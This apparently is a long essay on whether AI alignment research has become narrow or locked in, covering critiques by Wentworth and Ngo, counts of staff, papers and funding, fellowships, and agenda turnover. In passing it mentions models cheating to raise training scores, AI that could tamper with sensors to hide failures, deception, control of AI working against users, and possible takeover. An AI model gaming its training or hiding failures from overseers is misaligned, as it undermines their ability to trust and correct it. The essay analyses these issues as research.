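In all three fields, researchers who disagreed with the majority found support that the majority did not control. Hinton found it at CIFAR, du Toit in South African geology, and some Alzheimer's researchers at private foundations that looked for alternatives to amyloid. This support was usually modest, but it lasted for years.

Argument alone changed few minds. Neural networks and continental drift gained acceptance because researchers used tools that other people had paid for to get results that opponents found very hard to explain away. A funder who wanted to settle either question in 1950 could hardly have known to invest in video games or submarine detection, but it could have supported a few researchers who would recognise how such tools could help when they arrived.

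Geologists and AI researchers changed their minds within about five years of getting strong evidence, so they were evidently less stubborn than their decades of rejecting these ideas might suggest. Alzheimer's researchers have had no comparable evidence, because each test takes years and thousands of patients and may still be ambiguous. When tests are this slow and inconclusive, researchers can't count on a decisive result to correct their mistakes, so it matters more to fund several ideas.

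### The dissenters who were wrong

Cases like these suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy only by those who succeeded with it. Suppose that 100 unpopular ideas each have a stubborn defender and that five of the ideas are right. If historians write only about those five, every stubborn defender they describe will have been right, although 95 of the 100 were wrong.

The career of the Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey shows that a scientist's stubbornness is little evidence that he is right. Carey defended continental drift when it was unpopular and organised an international symposium on it in 1956. He also believed that the continents had separated because the earth was expanding, and he still believed it long after nearly all his colleagues had accepted plate tectonics. In 2011 a NASA-led team found that the earth's radius was changing by about 0.1 millimetres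 a year, too little to distinguish from zero. Carey was about equally independent-minded on both questions, and in 1956 an outsider would have had trouble telling which of his ideas deserved funding.

Histories of winners also become simpler as they are retold. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert complains that the standard history of neural networks casts him in a "romantic story" that resembles a fairy tale. The version in which one hostile book killed a promising field leaves out that some groups had already given up and that computers were too slow.

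There is also an opposite bias, because historians can't count a good idea as a case of lock-in if it lost its last supporter and nobody has rediscovered it. We therefore can't use successful revivals to estimate how often dissenters are right or how often fields stay closed by mistake. A funder would learn more from a full list of long-running programmes for unpopular ideas, including those that produced nothing, than from another account of how CIFAR backed Hinton.

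## Who says alignment research is stuck, and what is the reply?

Alignment research also has dissenters, and an outsider today would find them as hard to judge as Carey was in 1956. Critics now complain that the field has settled on the wrong things, after years in which a common worry was that it had not settled on anything.

### Does the field have a paradigm yet?

If alignment is pre-paradigmatic, it makes sense to work on the basics first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early theoretical work, tried to do this by resolving conceptual confusions. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI said in 2015 that MIRI's guiding question was what people would still not be able to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler".

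However, the field already has several paradigms by Kuhn's definition. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each trained a language model with human feedback. A newcomer can learn the method from their papers and do normal science with it. Interpretability researchers have their own model solutions, such as the early work of Chris Olah's team on small circuits inside neural networks.

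Both descriptions can be true. Kuhn accepted in a 1970 postscript to his book that the rival schools of an immature science have paradigms too. Alignment researchers share methods, but they have no agreed way to measure progress and disagree widely about how much those methods have achieved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, according to *No, alignment isn't solved*, on the news site Transformer. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives a guess of 10 to 20% for how much of the work is done. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the theory group Timaeus founded an organisation called Sequent because "alignment is not on track", according to *Import AI 461*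 (Clark, 2026).

### Working where the light is

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes the fullest case that the field has gone wrong in this way. Wentworth, who works mainly on theory, had hoped that the field would form a paradigm and speed up. He now thinks that "streetlighting" has won, a term from the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

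His main explanation holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field through short fellowships or grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it could fool the cameras and other sensors people use to check it. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. After a few months, Alice correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has a few small results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see those results, while it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

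This kind of selection can work quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easier one. Each year, 70% of those on the hard problem leave it, compared with 20% of those on the easier one. After three years, only one or two people remain on the hard problem and about 26 on the easier one, which then has 95% of the remaining researchers even though newcomers chose the two equally.

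Wentworth points out that a field would also fill with people working on easy problems if those were the right problems to work on. His model shows how a field could end up streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy rather than because they matter, but the presence of many such people doesn't prove that this has happened.

He thinks companies choose theories in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's view can just about justify racing, so the company adopts a version of it that favors racing even more.

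Selection doesn't fully explain why individual newcomers drift towards easier problems, so Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, like Alice, works on latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could hide its failures by tampering with its sensors, and she briefly wonders whether one could do without reliable sensors. She sees nowhere to start, flinches, and returns to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, such as that the easier version is a useful step or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Wentworth mentions a puzzle-game workshop where players apparently did much the same. They assumed away a difficulty, then insisted that the puzzle was impossible without that assumption.

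People probably do flinch like this. But Wentworth also says that someone who flinches can always find another justification, so no defence a researcher offered could count against his diagnosis. One reviewer dismissed the essay as "armchair psychologizing".

Wentworth blames recruitment most of all. Many newcomers have come through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He considers them fairly typical science undergraduates, who lack the skill to start making progress on the hard problems. He thinks that takes roughly the skill of a physicist with a PhD, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He wants people at that level to form a community mostly separate from the current field. The same reviewer replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of fellows at MATS, a training programme for alignment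 researchers.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the field is too separate from others. It says newcomers can already train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving an "ideological island". The example of the refugee chemists supports half of Wentworth's proposal, since they brought knowledge that American chemistry lacked, but they worked with American inventors rather than apart from them.

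### Which part is the hard part?

All this assumes that most alignment research misses the real problem. Wentworth openly acknowledges the assumption and leaves the argument for it to other essays, including one that Soares published in 2022. Soares expected an AI's abilities to generalise to new situations much further than its good behaviour would. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but made them clever enough to invent contraception. He reviewed several proposals by other researchers and argued that most did not address this difficulty.

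If Soares is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about later ones, and methods that improve it may fail when they matter most. The record so far is mixed. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), a reply to Ngo, argues that recent models have provided a lot of evidence for the older theory of AI risk, for instance by cheating to raise their training scores. On this view, the theory won few converts in machine learning at first because it lacked experiments, much as continental drift did before the sea floor was surveyed.

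But Ngo, himself a severe critic of the field, thinks the alignment researcher Paul Christiano correctly predicted that AI would improve much more gradually than MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected. Gradual improvement gives researchers more chances to notice failures and try again.

### Is it a mistake to prefer problems one can solve?

Wentworth's hostile reviewer thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct choice of tractable problems. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 10 and solving an easy one is worth 1, but a year's work has a 1% chance of solving the hard problem and a 20% chance of solving the easy one. The expected values are then 0.1 and 0.2, so the easy problem is the better choice.

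The calculation fails if the easy solution is useless without the hard one, as Wentworth fears, or if somebody else would solve the easy problem anyway. In the comments on Ngo's history, one reader argues that companies already have reasons to fix failures everyone can see, so researchers who care about safety could add more by working on problems that are harder to demonstrate. Another replies that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to pause until someone solves it. In that case, extra work on visible problems could still help.

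This argument about neglected problems is probably the best case for moving people towards theory, because it holds even if mainstream work has value.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied differently to Wentworth. He said that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. Gao thinks at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that he was less worried about the amount of bad work than about its being the most popular. Gao said popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost nobody noticed the company's paper on how models improve with scale when it came out.

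Wentworth then conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His objection to interpretability is therefore mostly about time. He doesn't class it with the mainstream work he criticises, though many outsiders would.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, sees feedback as the great advantage of empirical work. In a comment on Ngo's history, he argues that practical applications show which insights are real, and that researchers who skip simple methods can't tell what a complicated one adds. If debate seemed to work, for example, the benefit might come entirely from the human labels. He suspects that people who judge progress by argument alone are prone to intellectual fads.

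But experiments need concepts too. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, someone describes looking up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and finding very different numbers. More numbers alone would not resolve the discrepancy, because somebody has to work out whether the experiments measured the same thing.

Theorists disagree about what they have achieved. In a comment on Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), an early contributor to agent foundations calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" without much connection to the AIs companies are now developing. Another reader doubts that anything as complicated as intelligence has simple laws. Ngo replies that people could have had the same doubt about physics before Newton and life before Darwin. His examples suffer from survivorship bias because somebody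 did find simple laws in those subjects, though he admits that other fields have not found them.

### Ngo's history of "pragmatic alignment"

Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers achieved little that matters. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and later at OpenAI, thinks they achieved a great deal, much of it in making AI more capable. According to his history, published in August 2026, a new approach took shape around the time OpenAI was founded in late 2015. Its leading figures were Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano argued for research on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that people build without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence.

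Ngo accepts that Christiano was right to expect such AI. But he thinks the approach decayed into "pragmatic alignment", in which people justified almost any project by its expected consequences and rarely accused one another of abusing such arguments.

His main example is ChatGPT. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed ways to train language models from human feedback. Several also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT drew on both. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a chatbot called Sparrow. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. By this account, people who worried about AI helped build the forerunners of all three companies' chatbots.

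It is hard to say how much this sped up AI. Christiano believes that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo cites an OpenAI test in which raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to a model over 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. But the smaller model had been trained on the preferences of similar raters, and Ngo now accepts that accounting for this could shrink its advantage considerably.

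The three companies' convergence on one method is weaker evidence in its favor than it would be if their researchers had worked independently. Independent researchers may choose the same method because they all run into the same obstacle, in this case that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But Irving had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so the same people carried the idea between companies. The method may still have spread because it worked.

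Ngo's history is most persuasive on the reluctance to criticise. When he reread an old post questioning the community's silence about AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 adds that the company used to guide researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal campaigning.

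Jan Kulveit describes a less visible penalty for his research group in Prague. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, but published none of them and worked on theory instead. He says it got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding has grown since 2026. These accounts are a few people's recollections, but they come from several organisations. They also suggest how researchers who disagree could be put at a disadvantage without anyone intending to punish them, much as eminent biologists seem to have deterred outsiders without doing anything to keep them out.

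Ngo's critics offer simpler explanations for what happened. One, commenting on his first post, suggests that AI was much easier to make capable than to align, so it isn't clear that any feasible strategy would have done much better. Others think the researchers honestly disagreed with Ngo about the facts, such as how much future AI systems will help with alignment. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI, points out that the earlier theorists, whom Ngo admires for their clarity, had planned to build a self-improving AI themselves with a small team. Ngo suspects that Dai overstates this.

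### What would change their minds?

Marks says more plainly than most people in the dispute what would persuade him. In his exchange with Ngo, he agrees that his policy is much the same as Christiano's was and that he should abandon it if it made things worse. But he also wants to count its benefits, which he thinks include that today's models cause far less havoc than they could and that they write out their reasoning in language people can read, which they might not have done.

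Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He would assume that such claims are rationalisations unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. He says his case rests more on how badly people reasoned than on how much harm they did. His case is hard to refute because a researcher who defends her record has to say what would have happened without her, which is the kind of claim he distrusts.

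Both sides also lack a test that would show in time that their approach was failing. Marks hopes to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Ngo objects that such a plan can seem to be working until an AI takes over. Ngo's own standard is that people of high integrity should do research aimed at deep scientific understanding, but no particular result would show that this approach had failed. He has promised to reconsider his plans if he makes no significant progress by the end of the year, but he has not defined significant progress.

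Some observations should still count as evidence for one side or the other. Mainstream researchers should worry if a method that worked on one generation of models broke down on a much more capable one, as Soares's argument predicts. Wentworth and Soares should worry less if mainstream methods survived several large jumps in ability, although Soares could answer that the decisive jump had yet to come. Wentworth and Soares should also reconsider if strong theorists had several years of secure funding and still produced nothing that anyone else could use.

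Critics sometimes change their minds. Ngo had claimed that Amodei was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling, but he withdrew the claim after a reader showed that the company had delayed the paper for about six months. He also became more willing to see training from human feedback as a reasonable bet when he learned that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper on it.

Existing data can test part of the claim that alignment and capabilities work have blurred together. According to a commenter on Ngo's history, the study *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested, including those for training from human feedback, were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. A better score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect a more capable model rather than progress specific to safety. This supports Ngo's view that the label "alignment research" can mislead,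 but it doesn't show that the research sped up AI.

Wentworth's selection model is also testable, because fellowship programmes and funders know what people proposed to work on. They could follow everyone who started on a hard problem or an easier one, including those who left the field, and compare how many in each group got a second grant. If Wentworth is right, people who started on hard problems should lose their funding more often than people who started on easier ones, even when reviewers who don't know their results rate them as equally able. The same records could show whether physicists stay with hard problems longer than computer science graduates do, but not whether someone flinched from a hard problem.

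## How concentrated are alignment's topics, money and training?

Wentworth's complaint implies, in part, that most alignment researchers work on a few tractable topics and hardly any work on theory. Several people have counted the field's staff and papers and found very little theory, but how narrow the rest of the field looks depends a lot on what they counted.

### Counting staff

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed list of staff. It covers technical AI safety, which is a little broader than alignment because it includes work such as protecting models from attackers. McAleese lists 67 active organisations with 604 full-time staff, and estimates that another 500 people work on AI policy, governance and advocacy.

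He puts each organisation in one category. The largest categories are miscellaneous research (190 people), interpretability (122), evaluations (100) and language model safety (82). Agent foundations and other theory together have 12 people, or 2%. They had 22 until 2024, when MIRI closed its technical research and turned to advocacy.

A concentration index sums this up in one number. To calculate it, one squares each category's share and adds up the squares. Two equal categories give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten equal categories give 0.1, so one divided by the index is the effective number of equal-sized categories. In McAleese's table, the four largest categories have 31.5%, 20.2%, 16.6% and 13.6% of the staff, and the other thirteen add very little:

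0.315² + 0.202² + 0.166² + 0.136² + 0.005 ≈ 0.19

The field is therefore about as concentrated as one divided equally among five topics. Its staff are much less concentrated by employer. The same calculation by organisation gives 0.03, equivalent to about 31 employers of equal size, and the largest employer, the UK AI Security Institute, has 8% of the staff.

These results are much less reliable than they look. McAleese says the staff numbers are intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn and what each organisation has published. One commenter noticed that his estimates for past years keep rising as he discovers more organisations, and suggested the current total might be 50 to 100% too low.

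The categories are a bigger problem. Anthropic's 40 staff make up a third of the people counted under interpretability, although Anthropic also has teams for evaluations, oversight, control and several other subjects. The miscellaneous category includes Google DeepMind's safety researchers, who follow several agendas, and the staff of MATS, who mostly run a training programme. If each of the 15 miscellaneous organisations counted as a separate topic, the index would fall to 0.10, equivalent to about ten topics.

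McAleese also leaves out most of the people who train commercial models to behave well. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment (repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs), most of them on companies' post-training teams. Adding 500 people as a single category would give that category 45% of the staff and raise the index to 0.26, equivalent to fewer than four topics. Whether they belong in the count is debatable, because post-training also makes models more useful to customers.

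So one can get anywhere from four to ten topics from much the same data. Counting topics also can't show whether researchers share assumptions. Arb Research lists several assumptions that iterative alignment tends to rely on, for example that AI will improve fairly smoothly, that models won't deceive people successfully on their first attempt, and that they will learn roughly human concepts. Researchers who agreed on all of these could work on ten different topics and still all make the same mistake.

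### Counting papers

A newer count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers papers instead of people. It used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Interpretability accounts for 35% of the safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19%, and alignment training for 18%. Agent foundations has 37 papers, or 1.7%, which is close to its share of the staff McAleese counted.

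The index for these papers is 0.20, or 4.9 effective topics. The index for staff is almost the same, but this is largely a coincidence, because staff and papers are distributed differently across topics. Evaluations have 17% of the staff but only about 5% of the papers. Control, which tries to get useful work out of an AI safely even if it is working against its users, has 11 staff and two papers. The organisations that do this work probably publish much of it as reports and blog posts, which conference counts don't include.

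Silva and Oduro also find only 28 papers in total on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, and conclude that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. This conclusion goes too far because each paper gets only one main topic. A paper on detecting deception from a model's internal workings, for example, could easily count as interpretability.

AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, is a useful comparison. Silva and Oduro classified 4,226 ethics papers from the same conferences with the same method. They used 20 topics for ethics and 19 for safety, and also sorted each set into seven broad groups. The table shows the index for both fields and the different versions of the staff count.

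| What is counted | Categories | Index | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety staff | 17 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Safety staff, with miscellaneous organisations separate | 31 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| Safety staff, plus 500 in post-training | 18 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Safety papers, by topic | 19 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| Ethics papers, by topic | 20 | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Safety papers, by broad group | 7 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| Ethics papers, by broad group | 7 | 0.27 | 3.7 |

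Safety looks clearly narrower than ethics by topic but slightly wider by broad group, because 42% of ethics papers are about some kind of fairness. Which comparison is right depends on how different two topics have to be to count as two. Still, safety doesn't look unusually concentrated for a field of its kind. Even interpretability's 35% is less than amyloid's share of Alzheimer's research, where about half of the NIH's 2022 funding went to projects that mentioned it.

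How narrow the field looks also depends on how safety is defined. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that were published up to November 2023 and gave safety as a motive. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers, such as how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. Silva and Oduro put general reliability work in a separate class, so they would count few papers like these as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that tying safety to human extinction excludes people who want safe AI but approach it differently. If they are right, the field looks narrow partly because its definition leaves those people out.

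### Has theory shrunk?

Theory used to be far more prominent. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 3,201 articles from a preprint server and the Alignment Forum, a curated website where many alignment researchers post their work. They grouped articles with similar text into five clusters. The largest, which they called "alignment foundations", had 988 articles, or 31%.

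Most of the fall from 31% to 2% in a few years comes from counting different things. Theorists mainly posted on the forum, and conference counts leave out forum posts. The 31% also doesn't measure the share of people working on foundations, because a few people wrote many of the articles. The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster wrote up to 444 of its 988 articles, or slightly fewer if they wrote some of them together.

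The group of theorists probably stayed small, and lost MIRI's ten, while hundreds of newcomers took up experimental work. Something similar happened to the older machine learning methods after 2012. We can't tell from the numbers whether newcomers to alignment avoided theory because it was unpromising or because it was hard to get paid for.

A few months before ChatGPT came out, Kirchner and colleagues thought the field's exploratory state might be a strength, because exploration helps keep a field from becoming rigid.

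### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Ethics researchers would be an obvious source of outsiders for alignment research, since they also study how AI goes wrong. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to examine how often the two groups work together. It didn't look at citations, so its results don't show whether safety researchers read ethics papers.

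They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from a list of safety terms and how many from a list of ethics terms, then scored authors by their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If people in groups of these sizes had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their own group. The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups counts in each group's percentage but only once in the total. For each such collaboration, these percentages imply about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83%, stay within a group. This calculation works only if every author in it is on one side or the other, but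 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. The 83.1% must either exclude these people or assign them to a side.

The method also creates some of the separation it measures. Two people who write a safety paper together both get a safety score from it, so they look as if they were already safety researchers before they collaborated. The method can also understate the separation, because a single ethics keyword is enough to classify a safety researcher as "mixed". The 51% therefore exaggerates how many people really work on both.

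Roytburg and Miller warn that very few people connect safety and ethics research. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the same authors lowered this figure only to 52.9%, so the network depends on a few people whatever the subject, and the divide between the fields adds only a little. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled data.

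The gap between the fields is therefore real, but smaller than the headline suggests. It also may not be lock-in, because someone who studies racial bias in hiring software may have little reason to write a paper with someone who studies whether a model hides its reasoning.

### A community as well as a field

Friendships, websites and shared moral views can also connect researchers, and counts of papers miss these connections. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Four activities hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

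They describe a typical path into the field. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. By then, the same community has shaped her choice of career, her reading and her idea of the problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on this research to warn about monoculture and the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

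This is a plausible account of how a field could come to share assumptions without anyone enforcing them, but it describes one community's practices and doesn't measure how many safety researchers belong to it. The proportion seems to be falling. At the two big machine learning conferences held in the first part of 2026, about 16% of the safety papers had a detectable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Some links are hard to detect, so the true figure is higher, but most of the papers probably came from outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. So outsiders are entering the field in large numbers, though many may be working on topics that insiders made popular.

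### Who pays?

Philanthropic money is far more concentrated than topics are. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder and probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. A more exact figure would require every funder's spending under the same definition of safety, which funders don't publish. Coefficient Giving's total spending for 2025, more than $1 billion, also covers global health, farm animals and other causes.

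Acknowledgements in papers give a rough check. Among some 2,300 safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. If these were the only three funders, the index would be 0.76, equivalent to 1.3 funders of equal size and far higher than for any count of topics.

However, 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. Universities, companies and governments pay for most published safety research, so a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities would hardly affect it, but the effect on nonprofits and training programmes could be severe. The field lost a big funder in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, dissolved after his company went bankrupt. It had committed large sums to AI safety and related causes earlier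 that year. This risk is one argument for having several large funders.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of companies' and governments' shares of the money. In McAleese's table, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ 90 of the 604 people, or 15%. Two British government bodies employ 51, or 8%. Adding the 500 people in post-training raises the companies' share to 53% and lowers the governments' to 5%. The companies' share of the money is probably higher than their share of the staff, because they pay well and provide expensive computing. The government figure leaves out public grants to universities.

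Companies also control access to the most advanced models. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago, a university could afford the handful of chips needed to train a language model. Now an academic who wants to know how a leading company trains its models to behave usually has to work there. Arb Research looked at five of the largest companies and estimated that even there, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each company, and less than 1% at one of them.

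Even the information about the field comes from a small group of connected people and organisations. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's review and helps to fund MATS, and a member of MATS gave McAleese data on safety organisations. There is no sign that this distorted any numbers, but a research group that none of these people had heard of could easily be missing from all their lists.

### Who trains the newcomers?

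Most people now enter technical AI safety through short fellowships. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish one in 2026, more than three for every member of technical staff in McAleese's table. If a quarter of those staff are experienced enough to mentor, which is a guess, each would have to take 13 to 17 fellows a year. Academics and post-training staff can also mentor, but the load would still be heavy.

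MATS, one of the best known of these programmes, reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation. It leads 48 of the papers linked to a known safety organisation, more than any other organisation. Those 48 are only 2% of all the safety papers at those conferences, so MATS has much more influence on the dedicated safety organisations than on published research as a whole.

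In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about who they wanted to hire. They said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they could take only those who needed little help. The best evidence that a candidate would need little help was having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from someone they trusted. Published papers counted for less, and so did letters from professors, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

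Relying on references is a sensible response to a shortage of supervisors, but it favours people whom established researchers already know. A good physicist with an unusual idea and no contacts in the field would probably lose to a fellow with an ordinary idea and a well-known mentor, even if nobody disliked the physicist's idea. Akerlof and Michaillat's model, by contrast, depends on biased judges.

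In the interviews, most organisations wanted "iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. MATS Research thinks the field might gain more from people who set new agendas. But an organisation usually needs only one such person, often its founder, so each can be right to hire iterators while the field ends up with too few new ideas. This resembles Kitcher's problem of dividing chemists between two theories, except that here the incentives push everyone the same way.

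The preference may not last. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. These are forecasts by the people doing the hiring, and when one reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, nobody had formally checked.

Fellowships may be poorly suited to finding such people. Some interviewees said three months was often too short to tell someone who is truly independent from someone who does good work under close supervision. If they are right, a programme could train hundreds of capable researchers a year without revealing which of them might take the field in a new direction.

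### The dismissals at OpenAI

Whether researchers suffer for dissenting is much harder to measure than the concentration of topics or money, and the evidence is mostly individual cases. In the most prominent recent case, OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over a "breach of trust". By the company's account, reported by the Associated Press, an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

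The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. They also wrote that the company's communication about the dismissals might make colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

An outsider can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. The dispute is about disclosure, and neither side has described it as a disagreement over which alignment methods work, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for rejecting its research approach. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dispute could still make people more cautious about criticising that approach, especially if they depend on the company for access to its models.

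## Does alignment research drop approaches when results go against them?

Concentrated funding and hiring by personal reference could narrow a field, but neither proves that it is stuck. How researchers respond when an approach performs badly is better evidence, because those who chose it for good reasons should be more willing to drop it than those who are locked in. The record for alignment research is short, consisting mainly of three annual lists of research agendas and two cases in which an organisation openly changed course.

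### How often agendas disappear

The first list, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, was published in 2023. One of its compilers, Gavin, wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. He also complained that nobody kept track of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed, or why.

The second list, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, describes 46 agendas, not counting a final section on organisations that do several kinds of work. The third, by Arb Research, has about 70. Matching agendas across these two lists by their summaries and named researchers gives a rough picture of a year's turnover.

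| Status in the 2025 list | Agendas from 2024 | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Own entry, sometimes renamed | 24 | AI control |
| Part of a broader entry | 12 | Lie detection by the group Cadenza |
| No live entry | 10 | Shard theory |

About a fifth of the agendas had dropped off the list within a year, but few of them seem to have failed. Conjecture, a company that wanted to build AI out of understandable parts, was still active but had published nothing that qualified for the list. Google DeepMind still had a team using causal models to study what AI systems have an incentive to do, although that agenda was no longer listed. Shard theory, which treats an agent's goals as a collection of smaller influences, had become mostly experimental by 2024, and some of its researchers appear elsewhere in the 2025 list. The compilers don't attribute any of the ten disappearances to a bad result.

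Agendas can also come back. In 2023 Anthropic had a project to make models reason in plain English, so that people could check the reasoning for signs of danger. The 2024 list includes it among the agendas with no public output that year. By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were funding work on monitoring models' written reasoning, probably because companies had started selling models that reason at length before they answer.

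New agendas are even harder to count. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally, was a new subject in 2025. But evaluations and red-teaming went from two entries to twelve largely because the compilers divided them more finely. *Methodology* describes the categories as specific to that year. The compilers also spent about two hours on each entry instead of one, and included roughly 800 links, up from 300.

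The staff estimates are even rougher. The estimate for iterative alignment fell from more than 1,000 people in the 2024 list to more than 500 in the 2025 list, but it is hard to believe that half of them left. Two of the 2025 entries on interpretability have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff. An entry can also keep its name while the work changes. A reader of the 2023 list pointed out that much of the research it described as "unsupervised", meaning that it needs no labelled examples, had started using them.

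Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, paid for the 2025 list and contributed to the 2024 one. A compiler who hoped for another grant might hesitate to declare a project it funds dead. There is no sign that this happened, and the lists link to published criticisms of many agendas. Still, the estimate that a fifth of agendas drop out each year is rough, and the lists can't show how often evidence was the reason.

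### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a larger model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people can understand, such as deception.

By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published work on large sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also released a big collection of them, Gemma Scope, for others to use. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported that the method had done badly on a practical task.

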